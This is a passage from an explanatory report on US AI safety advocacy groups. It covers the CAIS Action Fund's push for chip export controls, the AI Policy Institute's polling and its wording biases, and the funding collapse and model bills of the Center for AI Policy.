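- compute security, meaning control over where advanced chips go and who uses them
- preventing malicious use of AI
- US leadership in global cooperation on safe and secure AI

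The first is part of the paper's case for competitiveness, and the next two are part of its case for nonproliferation. International cooperation could support the inspections the paper's authors hope for.

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries, and the manufacturer may not know where a chip is after its first sale. To improve compute security, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating chips more like nuclear material, with licenses for sales, records of resales and physical inspections.

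Technology can do part of the checking. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which returns a reply only it could have signed. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. For example, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometers from the server. This can show that a chip sold to a company in one region has not moved to another continent, though it cannot give an address. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, proposed such a requirement in the Chip Security Act of May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a version in the House.

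The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, still has to investigate when a chip doesn't respond to a location check or turns up in the wrong place. When the paper appeared, the bureau had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and they had to check many other goods besides chips. It therefore makes sense to pair location checks with more inspectors, which are also easier for a bipartisan lobbyist to request than a new AI regulator.

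Arguing from national security helps the Action Fund reach lawmakers who would dismiss a warning about rogue AI, and chip controls appeal to Republicans and Democrats who already distrust China. But a legislator who hears mainly about American leadership may conclude that American companies should build more powerful systems faster, which is the race that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against. On its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, the group described its purpose as promoting policies to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI. Its website now puts maintaining US leadership first, followed by protection against national security threats.

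### The Action Fund in 2026

The Action Fund's staff page lists only Krovi, but at least one other senior person has worked there. Lawfare's *Brian McGrail* describes McGrail as policy lead and senior counsel, and as a former adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. His experience suits a group that wants stronger enforcement of export controls. In June 2026 the charity, the Center for AI Safety (2026), hired Phil Lau, formerly of Google, as vice president of operations to expand the organization behind its research and policy work.

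The group has also returned to the issue of regulating AI companies. On September 16, 2026, it joined 19 other organizations and five individuals in a letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories cited that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and accounts from several whistleblowers. They wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity," much blunter language than that on the Action Fund's website.

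The letter made three demands of any federal AI law. The government, rather than the companies, should set binding safety standards. Independent evaluators should audit advanced models, whether or not the developers agree. Congress should set minimum standards that states can exceed, rather than replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The letter did not mention chips, export controls or China.

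Consumer organizations such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Their support gave the Action Fund allies well beyond the national security experts it usually seeks out. Encode and Economic Security Project Action, which had sponsored SB 1047 with the Action Fund, also signed. Two years after Newsom vetoed that California bill, its three sponsors were asking the Senate to mandate outside audits, one of the bill's main requirements.

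## The AI Policy Institute and opinion polls as advocacy

The AI Policy Institute polls voters on AI risk and on pending bills. Legislators who have heard that advanced AI is dangerous may still want to know whether voters care, and the institute tries to supply that evidence. It reasons that politicians will find regulation safer to support and riskier to oppose if they see that most voters want it.

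### Daniel Colson's institute

Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023. He had co-founded Reserve, a company that offers financial services in countries with high inflation, and had spent about half his career researching sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute said it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to recommend legislation. It planned to use polls to become an authority on AI policy, build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act. It also acknowledged that voters cared less about AI than about other political issues.

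The AI Policy Institute is very small. In December 2026 its website listed Colson as its only team member and named no donors. Polling suits a group of this size because survey companies can supply the respondents.

YouGov, a large commercial pollster, conducted the institute's first poll in July 2023 and another that September, which the institute published as *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* (2023). The institute also worked with Encode Justice on a California survey about a forerunner of SB 1047, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. More recently the institute has run polls itself, including *New Polling* (2026), which surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten competitive House districts that January. These polls lack one useful check, because an outside pollster has its own reputation to protect and can object to a slanted question.

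### The first poll

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters across the country online from July 18 to 21, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Seventy-two percent wanted to slow down AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Eighty-two percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 76 percent thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Colson's group also asked voters about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, then less than two months old, and 70 percent agreed with it.

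The institute's announcement does not explain how YouGov weighted the sample, that is, counted some respondents more heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate. It paraphrases most questions and refers readers to separate tables. It also gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as both 83 and 86 percent.

AI Impacts, a research group, recorded the wording of one proposal that YouGov tested for the institute in 2023: "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research." Forty-nine percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. AI Impacts warned that the institute was an advocacy organization, but other polls found more support for a pause. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with roots in effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 adults that April and found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against after reading messages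 from both sides. YouGov found 58 percent support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The institute's proposal was harder to accept because it was a legal ban with no end date.

YouGov also tested how wording affected support for the six-month pause. It gave one group of respondents no arguments, a second the arguments in favor, and a third the arguments on both sides. Support was 58, 61 and 60 percent, respectively, so a sentence or two of argument made almost no difference. Pollsters had a much larger effect on the answers in California a year later.

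### The polling fight over SB 1047

The institute polled Californians repeatedly in 2024 about SB 1047, the safety bill that the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) sampled 1,000 people through web panels on July 9. The institute weighted their answers by education, gender, race, engagement with surveys and the 2020 election results.

Respondents first read that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to test it for safety, and would make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. They then read supporters' argument that future models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Last, they read opponents' argument that supporters were fear mongering and that the bill would create red tape, drive companies out of the state and hurt small and open-source developers most. The question ended, "Do you support or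 oppose this legislation?" Fifty-nine percent supported it, 20 percent opposed it and 22 percent were not sure.

The institute's July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points, which is large for 1,000 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3.1 points for a result near 50 percent, and a sample of about 355 would have a margin of 5.2. Weighting widens the margin because some people's answers count more than others'. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports that weighting multiplied the variance in its own AI survey of 1,320 adults by 1.67, which raised the margin from 2.7 points to about 3.5. A 39-point lead in the July poll is still far too large to be due to chance. But the stated margin assumes random selection, and web panels usually consist of people who signed up to take surveys, so the true error may be larger.

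The wording is a bigger concern, because the institute described the bill as a set of safety duties and left out the new state office that would enforce them. When it asked about that office separately, 53 percent supported it, compared with 74 percent for the safety measures.

A rival poll that August went much further in the other direction. For *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), the firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, then that SB 1047 could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for failing to follow "orders from state bureaucrats," and that some people expected such laws to drive companies away. They saw no argument in the bill's favor, and only 28 percent supported it.

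The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, attributed the survey to the Chamber of Commerce. Senator Wiener replied that the question was a "push poll," meaning an attempt to change opinions while claiming to measure them. The magazine cited the institute's polls as contrary evidence, including one with 70 percent support.

The institute had also criticized amendments that Anthropic wanted, using an August survey it published as *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*. Its best answer to complaints about how it worded its questions was a September survey that Colson wrote with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of the bill. The institute published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

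| Poll, 2024 | Who wrote the questions | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | Bold Decision | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | Colson and Ball together | 62% | 25% |

In the joint poll, 1,018 likely voters read about the required audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. They also read a more substantial case against the bill, which warned that it could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. Support remained well above 50 percent, which is good evidence that the institute's earlier results did not depend on hiding the bill's drawbacks.

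Stronger counterarguments did reduce the supporters' lead on other questions. In July, 57 percent agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 16 percent with the opponents'. In the joint poll, the figures were 54 and 28 percent. When Colson and Ball also named prominent people and groups on each side, the result was 48 to 33. Some of this change may reflect the public debate over the summer, or the switch to polling likely voters.

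Even fairly worded polls can record weakly held opinions. Respondents often answer questions about bills they have never heard of, and Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that AI polls could collect such "pseudo-opinions." In the July survey, 38 percent were unsure how their representatives should vote on SB 1047. But when the institute asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, 60 percent chose "just right," and many of them had probably learned what the bill contained a few minutes earlier.

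Respondents in the July poll also wanted Newsom to sign the bill, by 52 to 14 percent, but he vetoed it. Nearly half had said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would not affect their vote, so the polls gave him little reason to fear that voters would punish him.

### Two different levels of support for a ban

The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. It weighted the responses by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks, and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

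The survey shows how the alternatives offered can change a result. Respondents answered "Which approach to AI regulation would you prefer?" three times, each time choosing between a different pair drawn from three options: no regulation of AI developers; guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models; and a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems until research proved it safe.

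| Choice offered in June 2026 | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% to 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% to 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 13% |

From the same people's answers on the same day, an advocate of a ban could accurately report that 63 percent preferred one, and an opponent that only 21 percent did. Most respondents ranked guardrails first but would accept a ban rather than leave AI developers unregulated. Readers need all three results to see this, so the institute deserves some credit for publishing them together.

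Other questions in the survey were less balanced. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch," and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Respondents saw no arguments against either statement. People also tend to agree with statements in polls regardless of content, which is known as acquiescence bias. When the institute gave arguments on both sides, support was lower, at 71 percent for a bill requiring safety tests, 65 percent for a formal review before release and 55 percent for shared international standards. These were different proposals, so the gap is only a rough guide to the size of the bias.

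A third statement took as its premise that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and said Congress should address it; 84 percent agreed. A person who doubted the risk but favored oversight had no clear way to answer. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected to the same technique in a survey by another organization, Blue Rose Research. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, complained that the pollster had stated as fact that the economy is rigged and then treated agreement as a finding.

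The institute uses two-sided questions for many of its policy proposals, and did so before 2026. In a January 2025 survey, respondents read arguments for and against cybersecurity requirements for AI, and 64 percent agreed more with the supporters (AI Policy Institute, 2025). Its results from two-sided questions about specific proposals are more useful than its agree-or-disagree results, which give little indication of how voters would react once a campaign against a bill began.

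### Sponsors and the question of state laws

Groups that pay for polls can also influence the result by choosing what to ask. Since 2025, Congress has argued over preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws or bar states from making them. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology industry group TechNet, reported that 75 percent of voters wanted a single national AI policy. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that 59 percent opposed a ten-year halt to state regulation and that 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

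The institute's June 2026 survey helps reconcile these results. Half of respondents thought states should be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules without that condition, and 16 percent wanted no state regulation. Many voters apparently like the idea of one national standard but do not want to remove state protections before it exists, and TechNet and Common Sense Media each measured the part of that view that supported its own position.

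### Comparison with independent polls

Pollsters with no stake in AI regulation have also found that Americans are wary of the technology. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life that June, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. In the institute's survey that month, 56 percent were concerned and 18 percent were excited. The totals are similar, though Pew's large "equally" group suggests more mixed feelings than the institute's press releases usually convey.

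Support for caution is also high when news organizations and universities ask the questions.

- A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. The institute's 76 percent two months later came from voters who were asked what AI could "eventually" do.
- Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed.
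- Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement. Those voters disagreed about who should do the regulating.
- Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but increasingly expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

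In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it (NDTV Profit, 2026). The institute was therefore right about the general mood, even if its figures for particular bills need more caution.

### Support for rules and the priority voters give them

Public concern about AI rose quickly at the start of this period and then changed little. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 percent by August 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. Support for regulation was high from the beginning. In the institute's first poll, voters favored a federal agency for AI by more than three to one. In June 2026, they preferred mandatory government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, again about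 three to one. The questions differ, but the results show no sign of a large shift.

AI's importance as a political issue has changed more, but it is hard to measure. After the 2026 election, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet respondents named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

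CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in exit polls. This is compatible with Cygnal's figure, which reflects the issue that drove people's votes, because voters can call many issues major factors. The NBC exit poll offered six choices for the country's most important problem, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). The economy came first with 39 percent. AI was not on the list, so the poll does not show how many people would have chosen it.

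AI is still few voters' top issue, but politicians can no longer ignore it. Candidates campaigned on data centers in 2026, and opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Much of the opposition was about electricity bills, water and distrust of technology companies rather than catastrophic risk.

The institute has tried to connect AI regulation with data centers. In its June 2026 poll, 57 percent of respondents preferred no new local data centers to new ones with unregulated AI. When the alternative was new data centers with AI guardrails, only 38 percent still preferred none, and 47 percent accepted data centers with guardrails. The institute could use this to argue that regulating AI would make data centers more acceptable. But the guardrails included both job protections and safety rules, so the poll does not show which of them reduced opposition.

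### The AI Policy Network

Polls can interest lawmakers in AI regulation, but someone still has to ask them for a particular bill. Colson founded a second organization, the AI Policy Network, to do that, and it began lobbying Congress in early 2024. Mark Beall directs its dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. He was previously the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and he has testified before Congress, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall*.

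Beall worked in national security consulting before joining the Network. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that in January 2024 he was still chief executive of Gladstone AI, which the State Department had commissioned to write a report on the security risks of advanced AI. His experience gives the Network access to the kind of audience the CAIS Action Fund seeks, but the Network talks more openly about losing control of AI.

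Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) shows the difference. Effective that April, the firm registered to lobby for the Network on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence." Its three lobbyists included former congressman Chris Stewart, who helped launch Public First later that year. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists a total of $130,000 in four filings from Skyline. The Network also has its own lobbyists, so that total covers only part of its lobbying.

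Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, lists the Network's main requests as federal testing of advanced AI, safeguards against its spread to dangerous users, and preparation for the national security consequences. It connects these requests to two bills, one on federal evaluation of advanced AI, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, and one on outside audits.

Colson is the founder and executive director of both the institute and the Network, which are separate organizations. The institute calls itself an independent research organization, while Skyline's filing describes the Network as a social welfare organization, a type that may lobby without limit. On its website, the institute says Colson runs the Network "separately" and does not describe either group as part of the other. Skyline also left blank the section of its registration for affiliated organizations that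 help pay for and direct the lobbying, but that section would not show shared donors, staff or office space. Because Colson leads both groups, the institute's polls are best read as evidence from one side of the debate.

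## The closure of the Center for AI Policy, and other closures and mergers

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began lobbying Congress shortly before the AI Policy Network did, and it asked for much more. It wanted a law letting the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. In mid-2025 it ran out of money and stopped normal operations. Its director and one of his colleagues blamed much of this on how donors in the field treat political work. The donors have said little in public about their reasons.

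### From four volunteers to ten staff

Four volunteers launched CAIP in June 2023. They made their first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, joined as legislative director and ended up running the organization. For most of 2024 he also drafted its model bill, recruited its staff and wrote its grant applications.

Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. By Green-Lowe's account, Larsen found political change harder than he expected and doubted that such a weak group could succeed in the short time he thought was left before superintelligence. He also preferred research and forecasting to the daily work of lobbying. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

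CAIP had no full-time fundraiser until October 2024 and did not reach its full size of ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe estimates that it had the equivalent of about six full-time staff over its life. When he appealed for donations in May 2025, the full team had worked together for about four months.

### An open request for binding rules

CAIP wanted laws that would make companies less likely to build or release extremely dangerous models. Its main concerns were biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their economy and government. The laws would have covered only the most advanced general-purpose systems and chips.

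Green-Lowe knew of no other group that was a 501(c)(4), concentrated on Congress, publicly demanded mandatory rules for all American developers, and had a grassroots network. He chose Congress because it rarely repeals its own acts, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, and the federal government can override a state law. He also doubted that states could stand up to the companies. By his figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the civil division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million.

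CAIP asked for mandatory audits rather than a ban or a pause. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would protect people better, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when his staff raised the idea with congressional offices, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting," while proposing audits got them invited back. He left more moderate requests, such as money for NIST, mainly to other groups.

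CAIP had a list of smaller requests to make in years when Congress would not consider a comprehensive law. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) covered cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The 2025 plan kept the cybersecurity and whistleblower proposals and added a requirement that developers plan for the risks of frontier models. In spring 2025 CAIP also submitted 15 proposals for the yearly defense and spending bills, which Congress has to pass in some form.

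Green-Lowe expected Congress to act on AI after a disaster or a near miss, as it had passed the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. CAIP's job was therefore to have a finished bill and trusted contacts ready when that happened.

### The first model bill, April 2024

CAIP wrote two editions of its model legislation. The first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have created a federal agency with a Senate-confirmed head and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 calculations would have started in the lowest tier and faced no restrictions. Developers of second-tier systems would have had to register their training plans and test their models every month. If a model scored 80 percent on any specified benchmark, they would have had to stop training and report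 it.

Developers in the top two tiers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the files that contain a trained model) and deployment, and would have to apply again after any substantial change. Officials would score each application on matters such as cybersecurity, insurance, and the developer's explanation of why the planned capabilities were safe.

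In *RTFB*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill provision by provision. He welcomed mandatory insurance and was impressed that the drafters had asked developers to plan for a model escaping during training. He objected mainly to the scoring, which let officials weigh an applicant's reputation and resources. A company that followed every rule might still be refused, and a hostile administration could use that discretion to punish a company or keep out newcomers. A developer could also spend heavily on training without knowing what score it needed to release the model. But he also saw problems with fixed rules, since a careless company could satisfy them on paper and stricter ones would burden everybody.

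Libertarians objected to the whole idea. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning that people would need government permission to speak or publish. That charge holds only if releasing an AI model counts as protected speech, which courts have not settled. Another critic, Neil Chilson, attacked the emergency powers and the treatment of open-source projects. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor of *Reason* magazine that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them, and that open-source projects would pay no application fees.

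### The second model bill, April 2025

In the second edition, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, CAIP tried to attract Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy. The bill would have exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as systems built for narrow purposes (Center for AI Policy, 2025). That spending threshold was ten times the one in California's SB 1047, so at first the law would have applied to very few companies, if any.

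A developer above the floor would have to hire an independent auditor to confirm that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. The office could demand more safeguards, and the developer could not deploy the system without a permit from it.

Some developers already hired outside evaluators voluntarily, but Green-Lowe argued those evaluators had little bargaining power. Companies could rush them, or show them a preview version that lacked some of the final model's abilities. If the government could block a release because of a poor audit, a company would have a reason to give auditors the time and access they asked for. The government would need officials who could recognize a poor audit, so the bill also gave the office special powers to recruit technical staff and offer them salaries closer to what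 companies pay.

The liability rules were meant to cover risks that neither auditors nor officials could see. If a model developer, the maker of an add-on and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them, so a large developer could not avoid liability by passing the risky work to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue over major security risks, and groups of victims could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

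CAIP's proposal would have required wholesalers to report when they sold 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. The largest data centers would have had to meet security standards and verify their customers' identities. The rules were partly meant to prepare for a possible pause in AI development, though CAIP was not requesting one. Green-Lowe wrote that if the government ever decided to halt some AI development, it would first need months to find out who owned the chips and to hire people who could interpret that information.

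The last main part authorized officials to intervene if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, and provided compensation for innocent parties who lost money as a result. Green-Lowe feared that without agreed rules, officials would either hesitate while they worked out what the law allowed or overreact, for instance by nationalizing the whole industry. He admitted that in a takeover, these powers would help only if events moved slowly enough for a government to respond but too fast for ordinary legislation.

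CAIP's announcement of the second edition mentions permits only for deployment, whereas the first edition also required them for training. A check before release would not stop a model from causing harm inside the company that is building it. The bill had other defenses against such harm, including the emergency powers. Green-Lowe claimed only that the bill would catch many of the near-term accidents and careless releases, and wrote that it would not permanently stop anyone from deploying superintelligence.

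The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) invited congressional offices to borrow any part of its model bill (*Model Legislation*, 2025). No member of Congress had introduced the whole bill by the time CAIP closed.

Similar ideas reached Congress a year later, in July 2026, when the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published a summary of a bill to have the Commerce Department license independent organizations to assess very large developers. Each developer would have to retain one of these organizations continuously and give it access to unredacted records. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours, and the government could then consider an emergency order. No public evidence links Representative Lori Trahan's bill to CAIP's, and SB 1047 had also required outside audits.

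By then the political opening Green-Lowe had been waiting for had probably arrived. In a framework for governing frontier AI published that August, ARI (2026) counted three states with frontier safety laws and three leading developers with their own proposals for a federal law. It also wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases based on unspecified criteria. If so, officials were already blocking releases, as CAIP's bill would have allowed, but without the audits and published procedures it would have required.

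### What CAIP achieved, by its own count

Green-Lowe reported that by May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events, and that mainstream news outlets had featured it 46 times. No outside body has checked CAIP's figures. About 80 of the meetings had taken place by April 2024, so CAIP averaged roughly 25 a month over the following year. It had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress and their committees, and they tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter.

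Green-Lowe's strongest claim is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. He says the edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, and assigned new authority to an agency able to use it. None of the bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, citing Washington's norms of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check the claim or judge how much the wording mattered.

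CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. One bill offered $5 million to develop checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, and CAIP was its only listed endorser. Green-Lowe was alarmed that no one else was listed. He argued that a terrorist might use AI to design a biological weapon and then order the parts by mail, and that if no advocate endorses a bill against that, Congress will conclude that experts don't care. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed as a candidate, later asked AI companies about their voluntary security promises in language that resembled CAIP's questionnaire.

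In February 2025, teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to congressional staff at a CAIP event, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. CAIP planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall but closed before it could.

This was a respectable record for a group of that size, and it shows that offices took CAIP seriously enough to keep meeting with it. It is much weaker evidence that CAIP influenced the law. Tristan Williams, a research fellow at CAIP who later wrote an account of the closure, concluded that nobody knew how much difference the group had made. A donor deciding in 2025 could not tell from a list of meetings whether relationships that had produced no law so far would matter in a future crisis.

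### How the money ran out

CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team, and more than 90 percent of that went to pay and health insurance. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks.

Money had been easy to raise a year earlier. Several donors wrote six-figure checks in 2024 after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe reckoned that finding a new employee took 80 hours of work while raising that person's salary took one. He hired on that basis. Then funding fell by more than half in 2025, and he listed eight funders who had turned him down:

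- Open Philanthropy
- Longview Philanthropy
- Macroscopic Ventures
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- Manifund, a platform for charitable projects
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- the blogger Scott Alexander
- the donor JueYan Zhang

Five possible sources of funding remained, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but even a grant from either of these two might have come too late. Green-Lowe expected the institute to announce its grants in June and the fund to pay in September or October. Keeping the whole team from June through September would have cost about $530,000, more than three times what CAIP had in the bank. By comparison, the CAIS Action Fund had finished 2024 with about nine months of reserves.

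Green-Lowe said bad budgeting did not cause the crisis, because a staff of ten had seemed cautious given CAIP's 2024 donations. That is a fair point, but a group that depends on a few large donors and has no guaranteed income needs more than five weeks of savings. He had also found no sensible way to shrink the organization. Without a grassroots organizer, for example, CAIP struggled when congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented.

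The appeal did not raise enough money. Kraus announced in CAIP's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the organization was shutting down for lack of funding and was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future." He said there was a small chance that new donations would revive it. In CAIP's last normal week, the staff finished estimating what the model bill would cost companies and the government.

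### CAIP's own mistakes

Williams began his account expecting to blame donors' hostility to politics, but changed his mind as he wrote. Several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's own shortcomings had mattered more. The most common criticism was that it had hired too quickly. Some employees did not suit their jobs, the team lacked technical expertise, and a reorganization solved only part of the problem. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. None of the people Williams consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

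Some outsiders suspected that Larsen's departure was decisive, because he had the connections that made donors trust the group. Green-Lowe came to agree that donors had given his departure far too much weight. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, since Larsen left in spring 2024 and CAIP was still able to expand that autumn and winter. Donors may have been slow to react, or the departure may have counted against CAIP only once other doubts had accumulated.

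### What the funders said

Funders gave Green-Lowe only general reasons. Some had better opportunities, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. He could not find out what those third parties had said.

One major donor did describe its method, which was to try to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this should count against CAIP, whose bill was unlikely to pass but would do far more good if it did. In principle he was right, since a law worth 100 units with a 1 percent chance of passing has the same expected value as a law worth 2 units with a 50 percent chance. But nobody can measure a 1 percent chance. If the chance was really 0.2 percent, the ambitious bill was worth a fifth as much, and a donor who had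 watched Congress ignore AI regulation for two years could easily believe the lower number.

Funders who keep quiet may also know something they can't politely publish. During the appeal, one reader warned small donors about adverse selection, meaning that a group every large funder has rejected is more likely than average to have a hidden problem. Critics of a charity often want to stay anonymous, and a funder gains little by repeating what they say. The warning is sensible, but the charity can't answer criticism that isn't published, and if one funder is mistaken, every donor who defers to it can repeat the mistake.

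Green-Lowe's list of refusals wrongly included Manifund. Manifund's representative replied to the appeal, saying that the platform had not spoken with CAIP before and offering to handle at least $50,000 in donations for it, within the limit on what a charity can pass to a 501(c)(4).

### A high bar for all advocacy

Green-Lowe made his broader case in a seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He called several proposals "orphaned" because researchers had published them but nobody had turned them into legislative text.

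He blamed the funders' staffing and procedures. By his count, grantmakers with research backgrounds outnumbered those with political experience by almost four to one, and he suspected that the researchers understood and liked research proposals better. He also complained that applicants never learned what standard they had to meet. In an earlier job he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, which used a published score sheet that gave, for example, up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as promised. He wanted AI safety funders to write down their goals and how much each one counted in the same way, and to explain in writing when they departed from them.

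Before publishing the last two parts, Green-Lowe sent drafts to the five largest institutional funders. Several corrected factual errors, but none gave him an explanation he found adequate. One grant manager warned that public complaints might make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Some funders were already looking for such people. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision against funding CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June.

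Score sheets would suit lobbying less well than housing, because a legislator's readiness to act in a future emergency is harder to measure than the number of apartments. A funder that awarded points for meetings would also encourage groups to hold more of them, whether or not they were useful. Still, the request for clearer expectations was reasonable. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors wanted, he might have declined the job or changed CAIP's work to match.

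According to Williams, some funders who set a high bar for advocacy worried that a weak group might use up time congressional staff would otherwise give to a better one. He thought this worry was exaggerated, because an official who becomes interested in AI risk usually has more time for the next advocate. Representative Foster, for example, attended other AI safety events after CAIP's. Williams took the common fear of a clumsy campaign more seriously, but pointed out that AI was going to become a political issue whether or not safety advocates took part.

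CAIP's status as a 501(c)(4) also made it harder to raise money. Williams calculated that about 38 percent of US giving comes through foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching programs, which often can't support a 501(c)(4). Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, excluded 501(c)(4)s, and in spring 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP more than once, announced a limit on its grants to them. CAIP had applied to set up a charity for the roughly 40 percent of its work that a 501(c)(3) could do, and one donor had pledged money to the planned charity, but in May 2025 the application was still pending at the IRS.

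### Fear of backlash

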